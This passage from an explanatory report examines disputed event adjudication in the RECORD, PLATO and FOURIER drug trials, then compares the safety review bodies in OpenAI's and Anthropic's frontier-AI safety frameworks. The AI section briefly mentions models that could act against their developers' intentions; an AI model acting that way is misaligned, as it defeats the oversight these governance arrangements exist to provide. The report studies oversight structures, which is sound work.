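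That September the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients already taking it and those who could not manage with other drugs, including pioglitazone, its closest rival. Europe suspended sales. The FDA also ordered GSK to commission an independent readjudication of RECORD. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* explains that the agency wanted to know whether it could rely on the trial to judge the drug's safety.

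### How Duke searched the records again

GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute to carry out the second adjudication. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, by Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, describes a procedure designed to answer Marciniak's complaint that possible events had not reached the adjudicators. The original committee had seen only deaths and hospitalisations. Duke looked for signs of a heart attack or stroke anywhere in the database, whether or not the patient had gone to hospital.

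A computer program screened the trial's forms and its coded lists of side effects, and flagged 2,052 suspected heart attacks and 468 suspected strokes. Staff then read the paper forms, including the trial doctors' free-text notes, and found another 49 suspected heart attacks and 28 suspected strokes. After removing duplicates, Duke sent its own doctors 1,474 suspected heart attacks, 422 suspected strokes and 314 deaths. They confirmed 137 heart attacks, fewer than one in ten of those suspected.

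Finding information outside the database was much harder. A search firm tried to trace patients whose fate was unknown. Its work added 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, or about 1.3%. (Duke Health's *Re-Analysis of Diabetes Drug Finds No Higher Heart Attack Risk* (2013) mistakenly describes these as 328 additional patients.) Duke also wrote to the hospitals for missing details:

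| Duke's requests to hospitals | Heart attacks and strokes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 70 | 127 |
| No reply | 31 | 43 |
| Reply, but no further data | 20 | 61 |
| New data | 19 | 23 |
| Verdicts changed | 2 | 7 |

The two changed verdicts on heart attacks went in opposite directions, and all seven changed verdicts on deaths replaced an unknown cause with a known one. Some research teams had disbanded since the trial, others no longer had ethical approval, and some countries' laws barred access to the records.

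Two doctors at Duke judged each suspected event independently, and a committee of at least three settled disagreements. Nobody from GSK or the original adjudication committee took part. The Duke doctors applied RECORD's definitions and also new ones that the FDA was developing, which could count a heart attack or stroke even if the patient had not been in hospital.

### What changed and what didn't

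Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013), in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, compared the two adjudications using RECORD's original definitions. The counts give patients on rosiglitazone first:

| Outcome | Original count | Original hazard ratio | Duke's count | Duke's hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 154 v 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 v 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
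| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 v 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Cardiovascular death | 60 v 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 v 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

With the FDA's new definitions, the ratio for the combined endpoint was 0.97 (0.79 to 1.18) and the ratio for heart attacks was 1.15 (0.82 to 1.62).

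The Duke committee counted 184 cardiovascular deaths, 40% more than the original committee's 131. Both committees counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular, but they differed on when to call a cause unknown. If a patient with cancer died after months without contact, the original committee tended to attribute the death to the cancer, while Duke recorded the cause as unknown. The two agreed on the cause of only 79% of the deaths that both had judged. The second count added 28 deaths on rosiglitazone and 25 in the control group, so the ratio between the groups barely changed, as expected when errors are spread evenly.

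The heart attack results bear more directly on Marciniak's charge. Duke found 11 heart attacks that the original committee had not counted, five in the rosiglitazone group and six in the control group. It rejected three that the committee had counted, one in the rosiglitazone group and two in the control group. If the trial's staff had been keeping rosiglitazone patients' heart attacks from the adjudicators, a blinded search of the same files should have found many more in that group.

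Duke's doctors thought they had enough information to judge 94% of the strokes and 78% of the heart attacks they confirmed, but only 46% of the deaths. Without the poorly documented heart attacks, there were 56 in one treatment group and 51 in the other, so including those cases had not obscured a clear difference between the groups.

### The 2013 panel

The FDA brought the new results to another advisory panel in June 2013. NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) describes the agency's briefing papers. Most FDA reviewers endorsed Duke's second adjudication, but Marciniak did not. Three senior officials, including Temple, wrote a memo rejecting his criticisms and calling the data on deaths reassuring.

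The 26 panel members voted as follows:

| Recommendation | Votes |
|---|---|
| Modify the restrictions | 13 |
| Remove them | 7 |
| Keep them unchanged | 5 |
| Withdraw the drug | 1 |

BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013) reports that 12 of the 13 members who voted to modify the restrictions wanted to ease them. So 19 of the 26 members favoured looser rules, though every member said they couldn't completely rule out a risk.

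Nissen had accused the FDA of choosing a panel that would clear the drug. About half the 2010 members did not return, and by one rough count most of them had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. This is weak evidence for his accusation, because 22 of the 33 members had voted that way in 2010, so a randomly chosen half would probably have included a majority who did. But because the membership changed, the difference between the two votes doesn't measure how many people the readjudication persuaded.

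In November 2013 the FDA told GSK to drop the restrictions on who could prescribe and receive the drug. The agency said its concern was "considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* (2013) reports that GSK would instead have to offer prescribers training on the drug's risks. Few patients were left to benefit, as prescriptions in the United States had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

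### Did the second adjudication vindicate RECORD?

The second adjudication answered one of the two main criticisms well. Marciniak had suggested that the people handling the data had lost or misjudged events, which made rosiglitazone look safer. A different group of doctors, using a wider search and two sets of definitions, got nearly the same ratios. If the files were complete, neither the original committee's judgements nor the contractor's screening can have produced RECORD's results for heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

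The other criticism was that investigators who knew which treatment patients were receiving might have reported events unevenly. Duke could do very little about this, because a program cannot flag a heart attack that a doctor never recorded. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledged that the number of unreported events was unknown and that they could not correct other biases from the open design. An FDA reviewer who praised Duke's work on deaths still concluded that the design "irreparably hampers" any attempt to establish the drug's cardiovascular risk.

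The heart attack rate in RECORD was about 0.5% a year, less than a third of that in a similar trial of pioglitazone, so Nissen thought most heart attacks had gone unrecorded. But a low rate was to be expected, because RECORD had excluded people with heart failure or a recent cardiovascular hospitalisation, and only about one in six of its patients had heart disease at the start. Mahaffey and colleagues considered the rate consistent with other diabetes trials. Missed heart attacks would also have to be concentrated in one group to matter. Starting from Duke's count, about 16 more on rosiglitazone and no more in the control group would make the difference statistically significant.

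Follow-up for the combined endpoint was incomplete for about 340 patients on rosiglitazone and 400 in the control group, so that many heart attacks could have gone unrecorded. There is no evidence that all the missing heart attacks were in the rosiglitazone group, but the records can't rule it out.

The result for deaths is the most reassuring. Investigators have much less discretion over whether to report a death than over whether to investigate chest pain, and Duke was able to establish for 96% of the patients whether they were alive at the end. The confidence interval excludes an increase in deaths of more than 8% among patients assigned to rosiglitazone. Many of these patients had stopped taking the drug, which could hide some harm. But when Duke counted only deaths during treatment or within 30 days of its end, there were 57 in the rosiglitazone group and 70 in the control group.

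Duke also did not review the hospital stays for heart failure, unstable angina and other cardiovascular problems that counted towards RECORD's main endpoint. By the original count, 644 patients reached that endpoint, but only 319 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. The other half or so qualified through hospital stays alone. These were probably the events most open to bias, because doctors have more discretion over whether to admit a patient with angina than one with a major stroke.

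When the interim results came out, the rosiglitazone group had 267 events and the control group 243, including those awaiting a verdict, but the groups finished the trial level. The rosiglitazone group therefore added only 54 patients to the count after that, and the control group 80. If the adjudicators had rejected every pending event, the figures would be 104 and 121. Chance could explain the reversal. The publicity might have been expected to have the opposite effect, by making doctors look harder for trouble in patients on rosiglitazone. Duke found no such shift in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, so any change must have come mostly from the other hospitalisations, which it did not review.

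Even perfect reporting would not have settled whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks, the question that began the dispute. Duke's confidence interval for heart attacks runs from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase, which includes no effect and the 43% increase in Nissen's meta-analysis. If rosiglitazone had no effect on heart attacks, a fully blinded trial with as many patients having them (128) would have had only about an even chance of excluding a 43% increase. The FDA was right that RECORD did not confirm the earlier warning, but the trial did not refute the warning either.

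### Who paid for the work and who held the files

GSK paid Duke, as the FDA's order required. Mahaffey, who led the work, had received research grants and consulting fees from the company. Three members of RECORD's steering committee co-wrote Duke's two papers, including the committee's chair and the cardiologist who had chaired the original adjudication. GSK's staff reviewed the manuscripts for accuracy. The company was also facing about 3,750 lawsuits from Avandia patients in one federal court, as Associated Press' *FDA weighs lifting safety restrictions on Avandia* (2013) reports.

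These ties are less worrying than they look, because a blinded adjudicator who wanted to help GSK would not have known which heart attacks to reject. But blinding doesn't protect against a sponsor that controls the files, and GSK supplied the database and removed the treatment names before Duke saw anything. Nissen objected in an interview that "Duke could only adjudicate what was provided to them by GSK" (quoted in Husten, *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, 2013). Marciniak argued that the FDA itself should have sent Duke the data, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013).

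Neither showed that GSK had withheld anything from Duke, and the FDA's reviewer Preston Dunnmon found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety results. But Marciniak's suggestion would have taken little effort, because the FDA already held many of the case files. Comparing a random sample of them with the set GSK sent to Duke would have tested Nissen's objection directly. A regulator ordering a readjudication in future could also keep its own copy of the database from the day the trial ends and send auditors to read the charts at a sample of hospitals before the research teams disband.

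Uncertainty about rosiglitazone remained after the readjudication. For the 2013 meeting, the FDA updated its own meta-analysis of the randomised trials, which still suggested an increased risk, but far from conclusively. Its reviewers also found hints that rosiglitazone was less safe than pioglitazone. Mahaffey and colleagues wrote that a large double-blind trial would be the definitive way to measure the risk of heart attacks. The FDA had halted TIDE, a trial of rosiglitazone's cardiovascular effects, in 2010. Healio's *FDA panel in favor of modifying restrictions on Avandia* (2013) reports that Hertzel Gerstein, a diabetes researcher who addressed the panel, thought another trial would be challenging to run because the drug's reputation was by then so poor.

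## Disputed adjudication in the PLATO and FOURIER trials

AstraZeneca sponsored PLATO, a blinded trial that compared the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor (Brilinta) with clopidogrel in 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndromes in 43 countries. The first group of adjudicators changed the result considerably, although adjudication should have made little difference in a blinded trial. In RECORD, a second group of adjudicators hardly changed the result, but nobody outside PLATO has rejudged its files.

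### How the committee enlarged ticagrelor's benefit

PLATO's main endpoint was a heart attack, a stroke or death from vascular causes. Ticagrelor reduced these events by 16% according to the adjudication committee's count. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) cites FDA reviews that used the hospitals' own reports and found a reduction of 8%, which was not statistically significant.

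Heart attacks account for much of the change. There are two versions of the hospitals' count, one that Doshi (2024), in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, took from FDA records for the BMJ, and one that the trial's leaders published in *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*. The counts give patients on ticagrelor first:

| Outcome | Hospitals' reports | Committee's verdicts |
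|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks (Doshi) | 504 v 548 | 504 v 593 |
| Heart attacks (trial's leaders) | 580 v 618 | 610 v 689 |
| Hazard ratio for heart attacks (trial's leaders) | 0.88 (0.78–1.00) | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) |
| Hazard ratio for the main endpoint | 0.92 (p = 0.095) | 0.84 (0.77–0.92) |

The trial leaders' counts probably include repeat attacks in the same patient, since 580 against 618 would give a ratio of about 0.93 instead of 0.88. In both sets of counts, the committee added more heart attacks to the clopidogrel group. With Doshi's figures, the z-score rises from about 1.4 to 2.8.

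The committee looked for unreported heart attacks by following up blood tests that suggested heart damage, and it ended up with more heart attacks than the hospitals had reported. So although removing false events can make a drug look better, that can't be the main explanation here.

If ticagrelor works, such a search should find slightly more missed heart attacks among patients on clopidogrel. With a 16% reduction in risk, 101 extra attacks should split into about 46 on ticagrelor and 55 on clopidogrel. The trial leaders' figures imply 30 and 71. These are net changes, and neither comparison gives the number of attacks the committee added and removed in each group. A split this uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance if the committee added 101 attacks and removed none, but it could easily do so if the committee made 600 changes, including both additions and removals.

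The trial's leaders described the two sets of results as similar, and the hazard ratios of 0.88 and 0.84 are close. But a small difference can matter a lot to a sponsor when only one result is statistically significant.

### The list of 10,704 events

Victor Serebruany, a platelet researcher at Johns Hopkins University, went to court to obtain the FDA's list of every event the committee had judged. The list gives the hospital's diagnosis, the committee's verdict and the patient's treatment for each event. The hospital and the committee agreed on about half of the events. Most of the disagreements did not concern the main endpoint, and overall they were fairly balanced, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel.

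The committee and the hospitals disagreed on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main endpoint. The committee's verdict favoured ticagrelor in 139 of these and clopidogrel in 72. Serebruany and colleagues put the odds of this split arising by chance at 1 in 485 trillion, which is far too low. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either drug, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200,000 trials. Their paper has other statistical errors, including a ratio of 2.31 for heart attacks that lies outside its own confidence interval of 2.79 to 43.94.

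A more important problem is that the 1,878 figure counts only patients whose events the committee accepted, so the comparison seems to leave out events that hospitals reported and the committee rejected. If the committee rejected more of these in the clopidogrel group than in the ticagrelor group, part of the imbalance would disappear. Even so, 139 against 72 is uneven enough to need an explanation.

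Doshi found a similar pattern in 20 deaths where the adjudicators could not agree on the cause, 17 among patients taking clopidogrel and 3 among those taking ticagrelor. The database still gave a final cause for each. In six cases that cause changed whether the death counted towards the main endpoint, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor. Six deaths are too few to have determined the trial's result, but Doshi thought the pattern raised the possibility that adjudicators had known which drug patients were taking.

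Serebruany and colleagues concede that they have no proof of this. They suggest that the adjudicators might instead have received less complete files on ticagrelor patients. Ticagrelor can cause breathlessness and more bleeding, so adjudicators might also have guessed the treatment when a file mentioned either.

The two sides also disagree about how well the hospitals maintained blinding. AstraZeneca's *Clinical Overview* (2009), part of its application to regulators, reports that investigators broke the treatment code early for 32 patients. A critical paper summarised in Healio's *DOJ closes investigation into clinical trial for ticagrelor* (2014) reports at least 452 unblinded patients.

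Serebruany and colleagues also find it suspicious that the committee left so many events until 2009, when the trial was ending. AstraZeneca had explained at the time that there were too few adjudicators for nearly 10,000 events, so the pool grew to more than 50. By Serebruany's own figures, the verdicts favoured ticagrelor less in 2009 than before, the opposite of what one would expect if someone had used the delay to help the drug.

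Because so many adjudicators might judge inconsistently, the committee reviewed a random sample of just over 5% of events a second time before unblinding. AstraZeneca reported agreement between the two reviews on the efficacy events. But a 5% sample would include only about 11 of the 211 disputed events, too few to show whether the errors favoured one drug.

### Deaths from any cause

The best evidence for ticagrelor is the difference in deaths from any cause, which doesn't depend on the adjudicators' judgement. In the published analysis, 399 patients on ticagrelor and 506 on clopidogrel died, for a hazard ratio of 0.78 (0.69 to 0.89). A committee can change the recorded cause of a death but not whether the patient died, and Serebruany and colleagues accept that adjudication doesn't explain this result.

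The critics dispute the accuracy of the death records. An internal company report listed 983 deaths, while the published article had 905. Of the 78 deaths left out, 33 occurred after the follow-up period and 45 came to light after patients had withdrawn consent. The omission probably made little difference, because AstraZeneca had also given regulators an analysis that covered all but five of the trial's patients and gave a hazard ratio of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91).

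Some of the discrepancies at individual hospitals are more worrying. An investigator in South East Asia was almost certain that none of the site's patients had died, but the FDA's data show four deaths there, three of them on clopidogrel. In Canada, a cardiologist who had obtained a patient's records thought the death was clearly vascular, but the database listed the hospital's diagnosis as cancer. These cases came from investigators who answered Serebruany's requests for help, so they don't show how common such errors were. An auditor could find out by checking the deaths at a random sample of hospitals.

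### Who checked the hospitals' records

The critics' other main argument concerns site monitors, who are separate from the data monitoring committee and visit hospitals to check the trial's data against patients' records. AstraZeneca's own staff did this in most countries. Contractors did all of it in the United States, Russia, Georgia and Israel, where patients on ticagrelor fared worse than those on clopidogrel. The hazard ratio was 1.27 (0.92 to 1.75) in the United States and 0.81 (0.74 to 0.90) in all other countries combined.

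AstraZeneca attributed the American result to chance, the higher aspirin doses that American doctors prescribed, or both. Chance is plausible, because the company had run 34 tests for differences between subgroups, and one or two would normally be significant even if the drug worked equally well in every subgroup. The aspirin explanation is weaker, because the company found it only after seeing the results. Held, Cannon and colleagues (2011) had two groups of statisticians independently investigate the regional difference, including whether errors in how the trial was run could explain it.

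Robert Harrington and Lars Wallentin, who chaired PLATO, answered the point about contractors by citing an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians". Doshi found that its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had worked at AstraZeneca for more than 20 years and had been its chief statistician. The analysis did not disclose this, and Carroll said he had disposed of his financial interests in the company before submitting it. The analysis did not compare the overall results at contractor-monitored and company-monitored sites, a comparison that Carroll told Doshi "makes absolutely no sense".

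Comparing the contractor-monitored countries with the others makes some sense, although it cannot separate the effect of the monitors from other differences between countries. The adjudicators don't seem to be responsible for those differences. In Serebruany's table of all disagreements, 52% favoured ticagrelor in the four contractor-monitored countries and 51% elsewhere. Most of these disagreements were about bleeding and other events outside the main endpoint, so this is only a rough test.

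The two criticisms are also hard to reconcile. Critics treat the hospitals' reports as the more reliable count when they argue that the adjudicators were biased. But if AstraZeneca's monitors influenced what hospitals reported, that count is unreliable too.

PLATO's result is also less certain if the drug's effect really varies between countries. *Rethinking approaches to analysis of global randomised controlled trials*, a BMJ editorial by Brophy and Gelman, reports a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.72 to 1.10) from a model that allows for this variation. Brophy and Gelman also note that later randomised trials found no benefit. Eric Bates, who helped write the American guidelines that recommend ticagrelor, also finds the later trials disappointing, but thinks better stents and other improvements in treatment since PLATO may explain their results.

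The BMJ's second investigation, in June 2025, found inaccurate results in two published studies of how ticagrelor affects platelets, the blood cells that form clots, according to BMJ Group (2025). It also found that more than 60 of 282 machine readings were missing from the FDA's data. AstraZeneca denied wrongdoing, according to the newspaper Okaz. The findings weaken the biological explanation for ticagrelor's benefit, but they are not evidence about how PLATO's committee classified heart attacks.

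### The replies, the Justice Department and the interests on each side

In 2012 Serebruany filed a whistleblower lawsuit on the US government's behalf, alleging that AstraZeneca had submitted false data. The Justice Department opened an inquiry in October 2013 and closed it in August 2014. Harrington said the decision "should remove any remaining doubts about the reliability of the trial results", according to Healio.

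That is an overstatement. A department spokesperson told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the lawsuit, which is evidence against deliberate fraud. But the department did not publish a new count of heart attacks, and it reserved the right to revisit its decision.

Harrington and Wallentin had earlier written dozens of replies, accusing their critics of using evidence selectively and of "bad science". Neither they nor the two chairs of the adjudication committee answered Doshi's questions in 2024. The health researchers Erik Grönqvist of Uppsala University and Jonathan Siverskog of Linköping University did respond to his article, in Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor*. A natural experiment compares groups of patients whose treatment differed for reasons outside the researchers'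 control. It can help show whether ticagrelor works in ordinary care, but not whether PLATO's committee treated the two groups alike.

People on both sides had reasons to want a particular answer. Whistleblowers in such lawsuits usually receive a share of any money the government recovers. Serebruany had also received compensation for a patent application on the use of prasugrel, a rival drug, and consulting fees from the makers of ticagrelor and clopidogrel. He owns the company that paid for the 2025 analysis.

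His co-author Thomas Marciniak was the FDA officer who had criticised RECORD. Marciniak had also reviewed PLATO for the agency and recommended against approving ticagrelor in 2011, so in the 2025 paper he was defending a position he had already taken. His superiors overruled him, and Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Brilinta Review Sparks War Of Words Between FDA Cardio-Renal Division’s Marciniak, Stockbridge* describes a forceful response from the head of the review division.

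PLATO's chairs were defending their own work on a trial that AstraZeneca had paid for. Kenneth Mahaffey, who later led Duke's review of RECORD, co-chaired the adjudication committee. Serebruany and colleagues write that AstraZeneca approved the committee's membership and that an FDA inspector found no records of how its members were chosen. Bates told Medscape Medical News that Harrington and Wallentin were honest scientists with the highest ethical standards, and that a trial this old may not be worth readjudicating.

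### FOURIER: judging deaths from short summaries

Outsiders with limited information about each patient started the dispute over FOURIER. The trial tested Amgen's cholesterol drug evolocumab against placebo in 27,564 people with cardiovascular disease. It reported 15% fewer events on its main endpoint, which included heart attacks and strokes, but slightly more cardiovascular deaths, with 251 on evolocumab and 240 on placebo.

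In 2020 Health Canada released the company's full report on the trial, which ran to more than 25,000 pages and included a short narrative of the patient's history for each of 870 deaths. Researchers in Canada and Spain used these narratives to judge the causes of death again. One researcher removed the treatment, age, sex and race from each narrative, and others then assigned a cause using the trial's definitions.

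The trial's committee had given a different cause from the hospital investigator for 360 of the 870 deaths, or 41%. That is a lot of disagreement, but on its own it isn't evidence of bias. The new verdicts by group are more informative:

| Deaths | Evolocumab | Placebo | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular, original committee | 251 | 240 | 1.05 (0.88–1.25) |
| Cardiovascular, outside researchers | 150 | 125 | 1.20 (0.95–1.51) |
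| Cardiac only, outside researchers | 113 | 88 | 1.28 (0.97–1.69) |
| Undetermined, outside researchers | 144 | 164 | |

The researchers concluded that evolocumab might harm the heart and that doctors should be sceptical about prescribing it. Both of their intervals include 1, and the increase depends heavily on the deaths they could not classify. They counted 101 fewer cardiovascular deaths on evolocumab than the original committee did, and 115 fewer on placebo. The difference between those two reductions could easily be due to chance. If they had counted undetermined deaths as cardiovascular, as both committees did in RECORD, the totals would have been 294 on evolocumab and 289 on placebo.

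Sabatine, Wiviott and colleagues, who led the trial, replied in *Letter to the Editor* that the narratives rested mostly on what a hospital knew when it first reported a death. The original adjudicators had full dossiers, which could include hospital notes, scans, death certificates and autopsy reports. Two specialists judged each death without knowing which treatment the patient had been assigned, and the FDA audited the process and found nothing of concern.

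Two cases support this reply. The outside researchers had presented both as heart attack deaths that the committee had misclassified. According to the dossiers, one patient died in his sleep, which counted as sudden cardiac death under the FDA's definitions. The other slipped in his kitchen, hit his head and died of the injury. Because the researchers had chosen these cases as examples, the errors are good evidence that readjudicating from narratives is unreliable.

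Sabatine and colleagues also objected that a second group, which checked the new verdicts against the narratives, knew which treatment each patient had been assigned. If the checkers did not influence the verdicts, this weakness is less serious than the missing records.

The two sides also disagree about who supplied the broad category of death in the report. For 226 deaths, that category, such as "cardiovascular", conflicted with the more specific cause given beside it. The outside researchers believed the trial's committee had supplied both and contradicted itself. Sabatine and colleagues say the broad category was the hospital investigator's first impression, which the committee was supposed to correct.

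No outsider can check the trial leaders' account of the dossiers. The researchers asked the trial's lead author for more information about the deaths they couldn't classify but received no answer. European and Canadian regulators said they had never requested the individual case forms, and the FDA said a response would take at least five years. The researchers also had no narratives for non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, so they could not test the main benefit the trial reported.

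### What outsiders could and could not check

| Who | What they had | What they could establish | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of PLATO's published results | Totals by treatment group | Whether adjudication changed the result | Which verdicts caused the change |
| Serebruany and colleagues | A list of events with both diagnoses and the treatment | Which group the changes favoured | Whether a verdict was wrong |
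| Doshi | The same list and some hospital records | That some entries conflicted with other records | How common the conflicts were |
| FOURIER's outside researchers | 870 death narratives | Which causes looked doubtful | What the full dossiers showed |
| Duke, in RECORD | The trial's case files and database | Whether new adjudicators would reach similar results | Whether hospitals had failed to record events |

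Reviewers can detect bias between treatment groups better from an event list than from a set of narratives. Narratives are better for finding individual verdicts to question, but reviewers need the full files to judge whether those verdicts were reasonable.

### The record a committee should leave

To settle a later dispute, a committee would need to keep the exact file each reviewer saw, with clues to the treatment removed. An auditor could then test Serebruany's suggestion about incomplete files by comparing the documents available for each group. The record should also include the hospital's original diagnosis, each reviewer's separate vote, how the committee resolved any disagreement, and the date of each step. It should cover both rejected and accepted events, and state whether each case came from a hospital's report or a search.

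A separate log should record who had access to the treatment codes and when. The sponsor should document how it chose the adjudicators. A regulator or an independent archive could hold a copy of all records from before the unblinding, so nobody would have to rely on the sponsor or the trial's leaders to produce them years later.

With such a record, a new panel could settle much of the argument over PLATO without repeating the whole adjudication. It would review the 211 disputed endpoint events and the events the committee had rejected, mixed with undisputed cases so that reviewers could not tell them apart. This would be a smaller job than Duke's, which covered more than 2,000 suspected events and deaths, unless the committee had rejected a very large number of events. If the new verdicts also favoured ticagrelor, biased judging would be unlikely to explain the result, though incomplete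 files still could.

Committees could also test the blinding as they work by asking reviewers to guess the treatment after each verdict. If reviewers guessed right much more often than chance would predict, the sponsor would know that the files were revealing the treatment and could still fix them.

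## How frontier AI developers' safety review bodies are set up

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has written an equivalent of a trial's monitoring committee into its safety policy. At both companies, employees judge what the test results mean, and the chief executive makes the final decision alone, makes it jointly with another employee, or delegates it. Outsiders mostly become involved later or at the company's request.

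Each developer writes its own rules for these review bodies in a policy called a safety framework. The framework usually defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and states who decides whether a model has reached one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of danger.

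OpenAI's main review body is the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and compare the scores with preset levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The group receives the results in a capabilities report. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a report on the planned safeguards and judges whether they reduce the risk enough. It then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or adding safeguards or restrictions. The chief executive or the designated person accepts or rejects the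 recommendation, and can also decide without one, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

The Safety Advisory Group does the work of both outside committees in a drug trial. It classifies test results, as an adjudication committee does, and recommends what to do about them, as a data monitoring committee does. Unlike blinded adjudicators, its members know that a finding of High could delay a product their own company wants to sell. Score thresholds set in advance give some protection against bias, much as a stopping boundary does in a trial, but the group may depart from them after weighing all the evidence.

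The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board provides oversight from outside management. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, under the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, the company said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

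On paper, the board's committee has more power than a monitoring committee, but the framework doesn't require it to review every release. A monitoring committee reviews results on a schedule, even if nobody is worried, while the board's committee may need to know about a problem before it asks about a release.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each kind of danger and its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact or summarise them. It also keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. It doesn't promise to tell the public when the chief executive has overruled the group.

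These arrangements may soon change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold. The announcement still linked to the company's page on the 2025 version of the framework.

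The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team, which assesses catastrophic risks, remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether the team still exists matters because the Safety Advisory Group can only judge evidence that someone prepares for it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its reviews on risk reports, which assess its models' risks and whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report every three to six months. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

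The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

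Anthropic created the trust to hold the company to its public mission. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust also writes closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

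The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models look less dangerous given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. An extra check makes sense here because every developer can make the same argument about the others.

OpenAI's rule on the same problem is looser. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it judges the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. The rule doesn't specifically require the board's approval.

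The weakness in Anthropic's rule is that someone has to decide whether marginal risk plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so one of the two people whose decision would need approval may also decide whether approval is needed.

Risk reports don't accompany each new model, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. If only employees use a model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders read about the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review before internal use.

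The August report also includes Claude's review of the report's risk assessment. This review is hardly an independent judgment of whether Claude models are safe, though a model may be good at finding flaws in an argument.

Anthropic can change its rules between reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued five versions of the rules between February and July 2026. It clarified the threshold for automating AI research in April and revised that threshold in July. In May, it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

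A drug company that redefined an endpoint twice in just over three months, while results were coming in, would struggle to persuade the FDA to trust it. The sponsor of HA-1A had that problem after one change. Anthropic has a better excuse, because the AI abilities at issue are much harder to define than a death or a stroke, and it publishes each change with an explanation. But the people proposing the changes can know how the latest models performed.

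The policy also commits Anthropic to less than it once did if a review goes badly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The current version commits it to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, no competitor is close, and it can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't matched them. It can still choose to pause at other times. The company argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

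### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

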